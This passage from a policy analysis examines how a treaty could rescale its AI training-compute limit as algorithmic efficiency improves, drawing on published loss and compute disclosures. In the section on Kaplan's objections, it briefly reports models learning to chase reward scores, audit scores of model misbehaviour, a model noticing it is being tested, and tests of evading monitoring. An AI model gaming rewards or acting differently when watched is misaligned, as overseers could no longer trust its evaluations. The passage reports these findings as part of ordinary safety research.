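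Whichever method the body chooses, it must count compute the same way when measuring efficiency gains as when applying the limit. Suppose a developer spends 1.2×10^24 FLOP on training one year, and the next year reaches the same capability with 8×10^23 FLOP of training and 4×10^23 FLOP of private data generation. The total has not changed, but a count that ignored data generation would show a 1.5-fold gain, and the body would lower the limit even though efficiency had not improved.

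### Gains that a training limit cannot reach

Some improvements need little or no training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) surveys techniques such as better prompts, access to tools, and programs that let a model plan, check its work and try again. It expresses each one as a compute-equivalent gain, mostly by finding published cases in which a small model with the technique beat a larger one without it. For instance, Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain is at least 20-fold.

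| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training for a 10^24 FLOP model | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20 | about 10^21 FLOP | unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 | none | 10 times |
| An agent program that plans and retries (coding) | over 10 | none | about 80 times |
| Picking the best of 100 answers (mathematics) | over 26 | about 5×10^20 FLOP | 200 times |
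| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | about 10 | about 2.5×10^22 FLOP | unchanged |

The third column applies Davidson and colleagues' percentages to a model at the Strict Threshold. Only the last technique would cross the Monitored Threshold, and none would reach the post-training limit. The gains are rough estimates. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single figure. They also warned that most techniques help only on certain tasks, whereas more training compute helps almost everywhere.

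More recent results show such gains in much stronger models too, though they vary a lot. On ten scenarios in *AgencyBench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did 20.5% better in Anthropic's own agent software than in the benchmark's general-purpose software. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) made one small change to the instructions of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Average scores rose in all four setups of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and in seven of eight maze comparisons, at a higher running cost, but hardly moved on a third benchmark. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) attributes only 2 to 4 percentage points of recent Claude and Gemini models' scores on a coding benchmark to better agent software. Replacing the model with a newer one in the same software raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%. These studies report test scores rather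 than compute-equivalent gains, so they don't directly give a multiplier for the treaty.

A training limit misses these techniques because they leave the model's parameters alone or barely change them. MIRI's draft explicitly excludes prompting from the methods it controls. Answering a question also takes far less compute than training the model. At 10^11 FLOP per token, a task that takes a million tokens uses 10^17 FLOP, so a thousand attempts would use only a hundredth of the Monitored Threshold. The extra attempts can matter, since *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study of six frontier models, warns that tests that allow little compute may miss abilities that appear only when a model can use more.

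*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes to estimate capability from a weighted sum of the logarithms of the compute used in training and the compute used in answering. An inspector approving a training run can't apply such a formula, because the compute used in answering depends on how much future users choose to use. The alternative is to control how people run models, and *Beyond Training* rates twenty ways of doing so. Working commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them, but none is adequate against a technically strong state that runs the model itself.

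Lowering the training limit would only partly compensate for these techniques, because they also improve existing models, which the draft leaves in use. The technical body could still set the limit with a margin, much as Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer" for model evaluations. A fivefold margin would make the initial limit 2×10^23 FLOP instead of 10^24.

### The rescaled limit

The basic rule is:

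new limit = old limit ÷ measured gain

To set a new limit, the body would divide the current limit by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since it last changed the limit. Dividing the original limit by the total gain since the treaty began is safer, because errors in yearly measurements compound under the first method. If the body overestimated the gain by 50% three years in a row, the first method would produce a limit 3.4 times too low.

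The next table starts from a limit of 10^24 FLOP and applies five constant yearly rates from the range of published estimates. The last two columns show how long the limit takes to fall to two important levels.

| Yearly gain | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Falls to 5×10^23 | Falls to 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.6×10^23 | 1.7×10^23 | 5.3×10^22 | 14 months | 7.8 years |
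| 3-fold | 3.3×10^23 | 3.7×10^22 | 4.1×10^21 | 8 months | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.7×10^23 | 4.6×10^21 | 1.3×10^20 | 5 months | 2.6 years |
| 20-fold | 5.0×10^22 | 1.3×10^20 | 3.1×10^17 | 3 months | 1.5 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7×10^22 | 4.6×10^18 | 1.3×10^15 | 2 months | 1.1 years |

At 60-fold a year, the limit after five years would equal the computation one H100 performs in little more than a second. This gives strong reason to doubt that such a rate could last, even if catch-up is briefly that fast.

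Once the limit reaches 10^22 FLOP, it meets the Monitored Threshold, and the middle band of approved and monitored runs disappears. The technical body would use those runs to track how methods improve, so it would lose much of its information just as the limit became most sensitive to error. It could lower the Monitored Threshold along with the limit, but after three years of threefold annual gains the threshold would be 3.7×10^20 FLOP, which sixteen H100s can perform in under seven hours. Hobbyists would then cross it by accident, which the draft is meant to avoid.

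The division rule assumes that the limit should hold capability constant, but not every threshold has that purpose. Erben and colleagues want the European threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so they recommend raising it from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They would lower it only as a last resort, because a lower threshold would cover many older models that pose little risk. This objection applies less to MIRI's draft, which exempts existing models. Another of their warnings does apply to the draft. If developers improve old models mainly through post-training that uses little compute, a lower limit brings many more runs under regulation and still misses the improvement.

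### The hardware floor

A limit is useful only if inspectors can tell when someone breaks it. The sixteen H100s that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored perform about 1.6×10^16 FLOP a second at full speed, or 5×10^23 in a year. If the limit were set below that level, someone could break it within a year on a legal, unmonitored cluster. The original limit of 10^24 is only twice as high, so lowering it to offset threefold annual efficiency gains would bring it down to that level in about eight months.

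The floor depends on the assumed training speed and duration. Scher and colleagues get the same speed by assuming FP8 training at half the chips' peak, which they call realistic but optimistic. At half the peak FP16 speed, the yearly total would be 2.5×10^23 FLOP. Erben and colleagues put most large training runs at two to four months, and in three months sixteen chips would perform about 1.3×10^23 FLOP at the FP8 speed. Threefold yearly gains would bring the limit down to that level in just under two years. A violator who cared only about the result might train for longer than a company would.

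The technical body could also shrink the permitted cluster. Scher and colleagues mention eight H100s as a possible revision, which would halve the floor and, at threefold annual efficiency gains, delay the limit reaching it by another eight months. Sixteen H100s need two years to reach the original limit. To keep that time constant, the permitted cluster would have to shrink as fast as the limit. It would be down to a single H100, which fits in an office computer, after 4.7 years at 1.8-fold annual gains, 2.5 years at threefold and 1.5 years at sixfold.

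### MIRI's case for restricting research

Scher and colleagues conclude that a treaty can't depend on lowering the limit indefinitely, because the clusters that inspectors must find would keep shrinking until an ordinary consumer computer could train a dangerous model. They doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and they think such monitoring would be morally wrong even if it worked. They also think algorithms could become much more efficient, because people learn from far less data than today's models do.

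The draft would slow the gains themselves by restricting research on more efficient training. It would also restrict work on training spread across unmonitored sites and on faster AI chips and ways to make them. The technical body would classify each restricted topic as either banned or controlled, meaning that states must monitor the work. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

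The argument is that, if progress would otherwise continue for decades, restricting researchers would be less intrusive than policing consumer computers, which would affect vastly more people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

Several objections to the restriction remain, some of which Scher and colleagues concede. One is that it would be hard to verify, because a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Barnett estimates that about half of the innovations he studied could have been developed with eight H100s or less, so the discoveries that would most undermine a compute limit could be among the easiest to hide.

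The restriction also limits speech. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private citizens produced it. Courts have not settled whether that is constitutional, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against a magazine that planned to publish how the hydrogen bomb works. A ban on teaching or publishing training methods would affect far more people, and much of the knowledge is already public. It would also be hard to define which methods the ban covers, since a more efficient way to train a model for drug discovery may also work for a general one.

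The value of the research restriction depends mainly on whether efficiency gains keep compounding once compute stops growing. In the model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, efficiency improves only about elevenfold in the ten years after experimental compute freezes. The limit would then be about 9×10^22 FLOP after a decade, and a permitted cluster of one or two H100s would preserve the original margin. Governments would not need to police consumer computers in that time, and a research ban would impose a large burden for a small benefit. If gains continue at even 1.8-fold a year, the permitted cluster falls below one H100 in under five years, and MIRI's argument is much stronger. The concern in the draft about a sudden discovery would apply in either case.

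A publication ban would also make the limit harder to set. Estimates of the yearly gain rely on published papers, test scores, prices and disclosed training details. Without new publications, the technical body would have to depend on monitored runs, its own experiments and whatever developers told it.

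## What do developers know that outsiders cannot see?

Developers already keep private most of the information needed to estimate efficiency gains, even though no treaty yet forbids them to publish it. Outsiders can test released models but must guess at much of the rest.

| What an estimate needs | What the developer holds | What outsiders use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Records of every run, including failed runs and data generation | Estimates from model size, hardware and prices |
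| Loss | Loss on private test text, for every model | Test scores of finished models |
| The gain from each method | Paired runs with and without the method | Published papers and small experiments |
| The newest models | Internal models | Released models, often months later |

A treaty body would learn most from data on how much individual methods improve efficiency. A developer can train the same model with and without a new method, at several sizes, to directly measure the method's compute-equivalent gain and see whether it grows with scale. Gundlach's team could run such tests only on tiny models.

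Insiders occasionally give an overall figure for algorithmic efficiency gains. Dario Amodei guessed fourfold a year in a January 2025 essay that argued for export controls on AI chips. He published no measurements to support the guess, so outsiders can't check it.

### OpenAI's loss figures

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the pre-training loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. He wants developers to compare themselves on this measure and base shared safety standards on it. In Kaplan's summary, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

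OpenAI measured its models' loss on code from its own codebase that they had not trained on. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 gives the losses of later models in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026): 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November.

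Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) published METR's analysis of the losses, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, two days after the release. They fitted two connected straight lines to the losses, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden bend is an artefact of measurement, and that OpenAI admits it had little held-out data. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the bend. He also passes on a worry that the figures may not correct for the new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens were longer on average, loss per token would rise even if the model predicted the text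 equally well, and the early part of the curve would look flatter than it should.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, accepts that the bend is real but questions its cause, pointing out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model of about March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements and then made larger runs with compute it already had. gw does not claim to know this is right, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

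### Why a loss curve gives no efficiency rate

Both better methods and more compute lower the loss, and OpenAI published no compute figures with its losses. Suppose that loss falls in proportion to C^(−γ), where C is effective compute and γ is the strength of the effect. Then, for an older and a newer model:

(old loss / new loss)^(1/γ) = growth in training compute × efficiency gain

Between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra the loss fell from 0.904 to 0.761, a ratio of 1.19. Calculating the efficiency gain also requires γ and the growth in compute. Ho and colleagues' fit put γ at about 0.05. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents of about 0.3 apply to model size and to data separately. If a developer divides compute optimally between the two, these exponents imply a γ of about 0.15, which applies only to the part of the loss that scale can remove. The table shows what the two losses would imply under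 different assumptions.

| Value of γ | Growth in effective compute | Efficiency gain if training compute did not grow | If it grew threefold | If it grew tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 31-fold | 31-fold | 10-fold | 3.1-fold |
| 0.1 | 5.6-fold | 5.6-fold | 1.9-fold | 0.6-fold |
| 0.15 | 3.2-fold | 3.2-fold | 1.1-fold | 0.3-fold |

Values below 1 would mean that methods got worse, which is implausible, so we can rule out the combinations that produce them. The remaining values range from a 1.1-fold gain, which is almost none, to a 31-fold gain over roughly two and a half years. The calculation also makes the generous assumption that a perfect model would have a loss of zero, and it takes its values of γ from ordinary text although OpenAI tested on code.

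Cotra, Denain and Cunningham also discuss which further data would help. Calculating an efficiency rate would require at least each model's training compute and, to find γ, the losses of several models of different sizes that used the same methods. It would also require the date each model finished training, because METR's chart uses release dates and a company may hold a model back for months.

Even a correct rate of efficiency gains in pre-training would leave out gains from later stages of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. The two models had almost the same pre-training loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

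Since early 2026 the mismatch has run the other way. Loss has fallen much faster, but the capability index has not sped up as much. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a research note of 5 December in which METR hypothesizes that the mismatch may arise because models differ in how well they turn extra written output into better results.

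### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with his own company's losses. In 机器之心's list, Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus had 0.295 in February 2024. Three successive Sonnet models, from June 2024 to February 2025, stayed at 0.279. The loss then fell to 0.250 by April 2026 and to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

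These values are about a third of OpenAI's, but the two sets aren't directly comparable because, as Mowshowitz notes, different tokenizers and datasets give different scores. Only the change within one company's series is informative. Anthropic's curve also became steeper in 2026, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's bend was purely an artefact of its small test set. The bend could still have come from either better methods or more compute, since both companies could have enlarged their runs in the same year.

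Kaplan's charts also include three models that Anthropic has not released, with losses of 0.238 in August, 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November. The August model had therefore almost matched Fable 5.2's loss, although it did somewhat worse on capability tests. On Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, the November model scored 186.3 and Fable 5.2 scored 179.4. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) takes a trend of about 29 points a year from a METR chart of Anthropic's models. At that pace, the 6.9-point difference is almost three months of progress.

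A constant delay between training and release doesn't affect the measured yearly rate of progress, because it shifts every date equally. But it does cause a treaty's limit to be lowered late. A limit three months behind the best methods would be 1.3 times too high if efficiency tripled each year and 1.8 times too high if it grew tenfold. If companies began to hold models back for longer, outsiders would mistake part of the growing delay for slower progress.

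Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributes this to algorithmic progress, which he says has driven most of the growth in capability in recent years. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier with no single run above 10^26 FLOP, even with no limits on its internal research. Compute would still matter for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

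Kaplan gives no yearly rate, but one can be inferred by comparing his statement with the capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The best models' yearly improvement on that scale corresponds to about 26-fold growth in effective compute. If Anthropic's models followed the same trend, methods would have had to improve more than about fivefold a year to contribute more than half of that growth on a logarithmic scale. That is somewhat above Amodei's guess from January 2025. The comparison is loose because the scale mixes pre-training with later stages and its estimate of how much compute adds to capability comes from Meta's models.

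Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added detail to the company's disclosure in posts summarised in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), but he published no figure for any individual model. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), McCandlish clarified that the totals include post-training. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's statement about "most" models could exclude the largest ones, the Mythos and Fable series.

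Nesov's reply also shows how outsiders estimate compute. He had guessed that the initial versions of Opus 4 took 3×10^26 FLOP, which corresponds to about 50,000 H100s. He based this partly on the model's price and Anthropic's plausible profit, which together limit how large the model can be. After the disclosure, he halved the number of chips and changed his assumptions about number formats, model size and how fully the chips were busy, all of which had seemed reasonable beforehand. Together with the new number format, halving the chips cut his estimate to roughly a quarter of the original operations.

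### Which way wrong compute figures push the estimates

Kaplan's remark that public estimates had typically been too high concerns only Anthropic's models. McCandlish believes that the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he can't see their data, so the same correction may not apply to other developers. If outsiders do overestimate compute, the effect on the yearly gain depends on which models they get wrong:

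measured gain = true gain × (overestimate for the older model ÷ overestimate for the newer model)

If outsiders overestimate every model's training compute by the same factor, the errors cancel. If the factor differs between models, the errors push the estimates of the catch-up gain and the frontier gain in opposite directions.

Measurements of the catch-up gain typically compare a leading closed model, whose compute outsiders have to guess, with a later open model whose developer published the details. If outsiders overestimate the closed model's compute, they will also overestimate the speed of catch-up. Suppose the closed model took 5×10^25 FLOP but outsiders put it at 10^26, and an open model matches it a year later with 10^25. The true gain is fivefold, but outsiders would report tenfold.

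The frontier gain compares leading models with one another. If outsiders estimate the training compute of older leading models roughly correctly but overestimate it for the newest, they attribute to compute some gains that came from better methods. On the Rosetta Stone scale, the yearly growth in training compute multiplied by the yearly efficiency gain must equal about 26. If compute per run grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, methods improve about 5.3-fold. If it grew only threefold, methods improved 8.8-fold, and if it grew only twofold, 13-fold. Kaplan's disclosure concerns recent models, so it suggests that the frontier gain is larger than public estimates.

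Missing models also bias the measured gain. Scher left out closed models that had no good compute estimate, and he and Shah discussed the effect in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Scher thought the omission could make his lines too steep. OpenAI's o1, for instance, would have reached Grok 3's level first, and if it used less compute, the line should have started lower. Shah usually expected the omission to make the measured gain too small. Both are possible, because leaving out a model at the start of a line exaggerates the gain, and leaving out an efficient one at the end hides part of it.

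Inflated compute figures also make a treaty's safety margin look wider than it is. If a dangerous model took 3×10^26 FLOP to train and methods improve threefold a year, a run at MIRI's Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP could match it after 5.2 years. If the model really took 10^26, a run at the threshold could match it after 4.2 years, so a technical body that trusted the higher figure would overestimate its margin by a year.

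### Loss as the yardstick for a limit

A treaty could in principle set its limit in terms of loss, without estimating efficiency gains, because loss already reflects better methods. A developer with better methods would reach the limit with less compute. According to 机器之心's summary, Pachocki values loss because it is a single number that covers a wide range of abilities, doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and can signal abilities that no test has yet revealed. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage that may carry more risk.

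Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and an early warning, but names three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The first is that loss does not capture the capability gained from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 on the capability index against o3's 149. A limit set between the two losses would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Three Sonnet models all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

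The second drawback is that a developer can easily make its loss look worse. It could change how the training steps shrink at the end of a run, train for a slightly different objective, or let the format of the test data drift from the one the model learned. These changes need not hurt the finished model, and customers don't pay for low loss. A developer has more to lose by making the finished model score worse on capability tests, because it must either sell a worse product or lie about its results, and auditors are more likely to catch the lie.

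Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. They could take a smaller pre-trained model, train it much harder in the later stage and even move some next-token prediction into that stage. He thinks this would be less safe because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated audits of four models that went through the same post-training, the larger ones misbehaved less, with the misbehaviour score falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan concedes that the evidence is preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested.

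The first two objections are the more serious for a treaty. A loss limit leaves out the FLOP spent on reinforcement learning, which a compute limit at least counts. Developers could also exploit a loss limit without breaking any rule on compute, whereas inspectors can check a FLOP count against the hardware. MIRI wants to regulate compute because inspectors can apply a compute limit before training starts. With a loss limit, they would have to watch the run and stop it in time, and by then the developer would already have a model close to the limit.

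Kaplan would keep loss as one measure, alongside capability tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. A treaty could also use loss as one measure among several, to check whether permitted runs are getting better for the same compute.

### Secrecy and the spread of methods

The best evidence about efficiency is also the most useful to competitors. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR received unusually deep access from Anthropic so that it could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI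 developers."

METR negotiated the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information. In a similar earlier collaboration, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the redacted and the unredacted drafts.

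Readers had little data to work with. dprkay redrew METR's chart of capability scores with different trend lines, noticed that two unnamed internal models had the same dates as public ones, and inferred that the internal models were earlier or later versions of the same pre-trained models. A steady acceleration fitted the chart, but a single jump followed by a moderately steeper trend fitted almost as well. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspected that the unredacted report contained Anthropic's loss figures, though he had no private information. If he was right, Anthropic decided within a month that it could publish them after all.

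Access doesn't remove the uncertainty either. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very unsure how to combine it. A treaty body with the same access should expect a range rather than a single number.

Developers can have reasons to redact besides commercial secrecy. Anthropic's stated concern was that the information could speed up other developers, which a treaty to halt progress would also try to prevent. Rivals learn from a total such as "our methods improved fivefold this year" that progress is possible and roughly how much, but a list of multipliers for each method would show them what to try. Even the total helps competitors. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's loss figures give them a clearer picture of its position, and McCandlish accepts that disclosing Anthropic's compute puts it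 at some competitive disadvantage.

backslashN describes a proposal called Plan A, which would require developers to publish their algorithmic advances. The plan assumed that publication is safe as long as authorities monitor every cluster large enough to use those advances. backslashN thinks Anthropic's compute figures undermine this, because a model near the frontier may need far less hardware than the plan assumed. Another commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier and a pause would have to be shorter. Nesov was less alarmed. He guesses that the methods developed during 2026 cut the compute needed to about a third, so if the first Fable 5 took 3×10^26 FLOP, matching it would still take about 10^26. That is a hundred times MIRI's limit, but nobody outside Anthropic knows whether either guess is right.

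### What developers would gain from misreporting

Under a treaty that divides its limit by the measured gain, every developer is better off if the measured gain is small, since a large one lowers the limit for everybody. The simplest way to keep it small is to hold back the best methods during monitored runs. Developers could also report worse results than they achieved. If γ is 0.05, overstating the loss by 5% would hide a 2.7-fold efficiency gain, nearly a year of progress at a threefold annual rate. If γ is 0.15, it would hide only a 1.4-fold gain. Developers could also overstate their compute. A developer that used 5×10^23 FLOP and reported 9×10^23 would hide a 1.8-fold gain while staying under the original limit of 10^24.

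A developer that wants to break the limit has the opposite incentive. If it trains with 2×10^24 FLOP and reports 10^24, its methods look twice as efficient as they are, and the technical body might halve the next limit in response. The prospect of a lower limit wouldn't deter the cheater, which keeps the whole benefit of its oversized run and shares the burden with every other developer.

Honest developers may also benefit from high estimates. A company with unusually efficient methods loses less than its rivals when the limit falls, because it can do more with the compute that remains. Fast progress also impresses customers and investors. Opponents of compute limits can cite a high rate of progress as proof that limits are futile, since a limit that has to fall twentyfold a year soon becomes unenforceable.

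The motive behind Anthropic's disclosure is hard to infer. McCandlish said that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss capable models, and that since June the company has recommended 10^25 instead. He also said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers. This makes his statement more credible, because the company has an interest in avoiding regulation, but it also advertises how efficiently Anthropic trains its models.

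A technical body couldn't correct self-reported figures by always adjusting them in the same direction, because the direction of the error would depend on whether the developer wanted a higher limit, a larger run or a better reputation. The body would have to know the developer's motive or have its inspectors take the measurements themselves.

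## How could a treaty body measure the decline itself?

MIRI's draft gives the technical body much of the evidence that outsiders now have to guess at, but it leaves the body to choose its own testing methods and doesn't explain how to turn the evidence into a yearly rate of decline.

### What inspectors could see

Article IV of the draft requires an advance report for each run above the Monitored Threshold, which must include all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The technical body's staff get supervised access to the data, and the body can refuse the run if that access is inadequate. The body also approves in advance small changes that the developer may make during training, and the developer must report each one it makes.

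The inspectors who check the code against the body's whitelist of approved techniques are not allowed to remove data or storage devices. The body can request the finished model and its checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Checkpoints show how capability rises with compute within a run. But a checkpoint usually does worse than a finished model that used the same compute, because developers make each training step smaller towards the end of a run.

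Article VII lets the body rerun workloads to check what a developer declared. Inspectors could repeat the part of a training run between two checkpoints and compare the FLOP and the loss with the developer's figures. Repeating 1% of a run at the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP would take a thousand H100s about three hours at full speed.

Under Article XIII, the body may require tests of any model from a declared run, and its own officials carry them out. The results help it decide whether to revise the FLOP thresholds, the permitted cluster size and the research restrictions. Scher and colleagues expect these reviews to show what capability models can reach at each level of training FLOP. They also want the body to keep up with new prompting methods.

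The closest precedent is START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet strategic nuclear weapons. Each side shared almost all the data that its missiles transmitted during test flights, along with the information needed to read it. The equivalent for AI would be for developers to share complete logs of loss and compute instead of summaries.

Articles IV and XIII only let the body examine models that developers choose to train. Those models would differ in size, data and purpose, so better results from one year to the next would not necessarily mean better methods. The body would have to train its own models to make a controlled comparison.

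### A measurement protocol

The body could combine controlled experiments like those of Gundlach's team with a capability scale like the one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The procedure would have six steps:

1. **Fix the reference.** When the treaty takes effect, the body records the best methods in use, trains models with them at several sizes up to the limit, and stores the models. The largest one's capability becomes the reference. Starting from older methods would inflate the gain.
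2. **Write secret tests.** The tests cover many abilities and include unpublished text for measuring loss. The body can give every new test to the stored models too, so it would not lose its point of comparison when it replaces old tests.
3. **Train new models each year.** The body uses the best methods it knows of and trains several models at each size, since results vary by chance. All models get the same post-training and the same compute for answering.
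4. **Fit a curve.** For each set of methods, the curve relates capability to the logarithm of training compute.
5. **Read off the compute ratio.** The gain is the compute that the reference methods needed for the reference capability, divided by the compute that the new methods need.
6. **Repeat and report a range.** The body repeats the comparison with other reference methods, such as another company's, and reports the full interval.

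The next table shows an invented example on the Rosetta Stone scale. Using ten times as much compute adds 0.39 units with the reference methods, as in that paper, and 0.45 units with the new methods.

| Compute with reference methods | Capability reached | Compute the new methods need | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 0.61 | 6.3×10^20 FLOP | 1.6-fold |
| 10^22 | 1.00 | 4.6×10^21 | 2.2-fold |
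| 10^23 | 1.39 | 3.4×10^22 | 2.9-fold |
| 10^24 | 1.78 | 2.5×10^23 | 4.0-fold |

The efficiency gain grows with training scale, so the body would need to train models near the limit. If it trained models only up to 10^22 FLOP and assumed the gain was the same at every scale, it would lower a limit of 10^24 FLOP to 4.6×10^23, but holding capability constant would require lowering it to 2.5×10^23.

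Small errors in the tests also matter, because capability rises slowly with compute, so a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in compute. If each of the two capability scores could be off by 0.05 units, the true gain could be anywhere from about 2.8-fold to 5.7-fold, rather than fourfold. More tests and repeated runs would reduce random errors, but not a bias that affects every test.

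The experiments would be cheap by the standards of AI companies. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the 2024 rental price of an H100 at about $3.44 an hour. At that price and half the chips' peak speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $1.9 million. The body would need to train the largest reference models only once. The new models would only have to match the reference models' capability, so they would need less compute each year and would be no more capable than models the treaty already allowed.

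### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun already works somewhat like this. Since May 2024, contestants have competed to train a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 on eight H100s. The record goes to the fastest run to reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text, and every record comes with its code. METR (2026) counted 77 records by March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describes the latest record of 6.7 seconds, about 400 times faster than the original 45 minutes.

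The yearly rate depends heavily on what one counts and over what period.

| Measure | Period | Total gain | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time in the contest | May 2024 to March 2026 | 31-fold | 6.5-fold |
| Training time in the contest | May 2024 to October 2026 | about 400-fold | 12-fold |
| FLOP, with contest gains spread over the years since GPT-2 | 2019 to 2026 | about 30-fold | 1.6-fold |
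| The same, including better use of data | 2019 to 2026 | about 300-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Cost of matching GPT-2's test score | 2019 to 2026 | 600-fold | 2.5-fold |

The third and fourth rows are Gundlach's estimates. The last comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), and includes the effect of cheaper hardware. Gundlach estimates that the price of computation fell roughly tenfold between 2019 and 2024. Removing that fall from Karpathy's figure leaves about 1.8-fold a year.

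Gundlach spreads the gains over seven years because the contest began with a model much like GPT-2, which was released in 2019. METR's classification of the records supports this. The first 20 records mostly applied techniques that researchers had already developed elsewhere. Of the 31-fold speedup, imported ideas contributed 6.7-fold, adapted ideas 3.0-fold and ideas invented in the contest only 1.6-fold. The 6.5-fold yearly rate therefore mostly measures how quickly contestants caught up with known methods.

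Training time and FLOP can also diverge, though they mostly fell together in the contest. Gundlach estimates that faster software and better use of the chips contributed only a factor of about 1.1 to the drop in training time between 2024 and 2026. The FLOP counts are approximate because AI tools reconstructed them from the contest's records.

Brunborg's record shows how a single trick can distort a fixed loss target. He used the computer's idle CPUs to build a table from 37 billion tokens of text, listing which tokens tend to follow each short sequence. The model gets the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On passages that appear only one to five times in that text, such as lines from *Moby-Dick*, the loss was between 3.4 and 4.6 without hints and between 0.03 and 0.19 with them. Brunborg notes that most of the improvement came from ordinary phrases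 and standard text, but these also appear in the text used to build the table.

Looking up repeated text in a table cut the record from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds, a sixfold gain. A treaty body that relied on this measure alone might cut its limit to a sixth, although the table doesn't necessarily make a model better at reasoning or planning. Building the table might not count as training under MIRI's draft, since it does not adjust the model's parameters. The body should therefore test many abilities and count the computation that goes into tables and similar aids.

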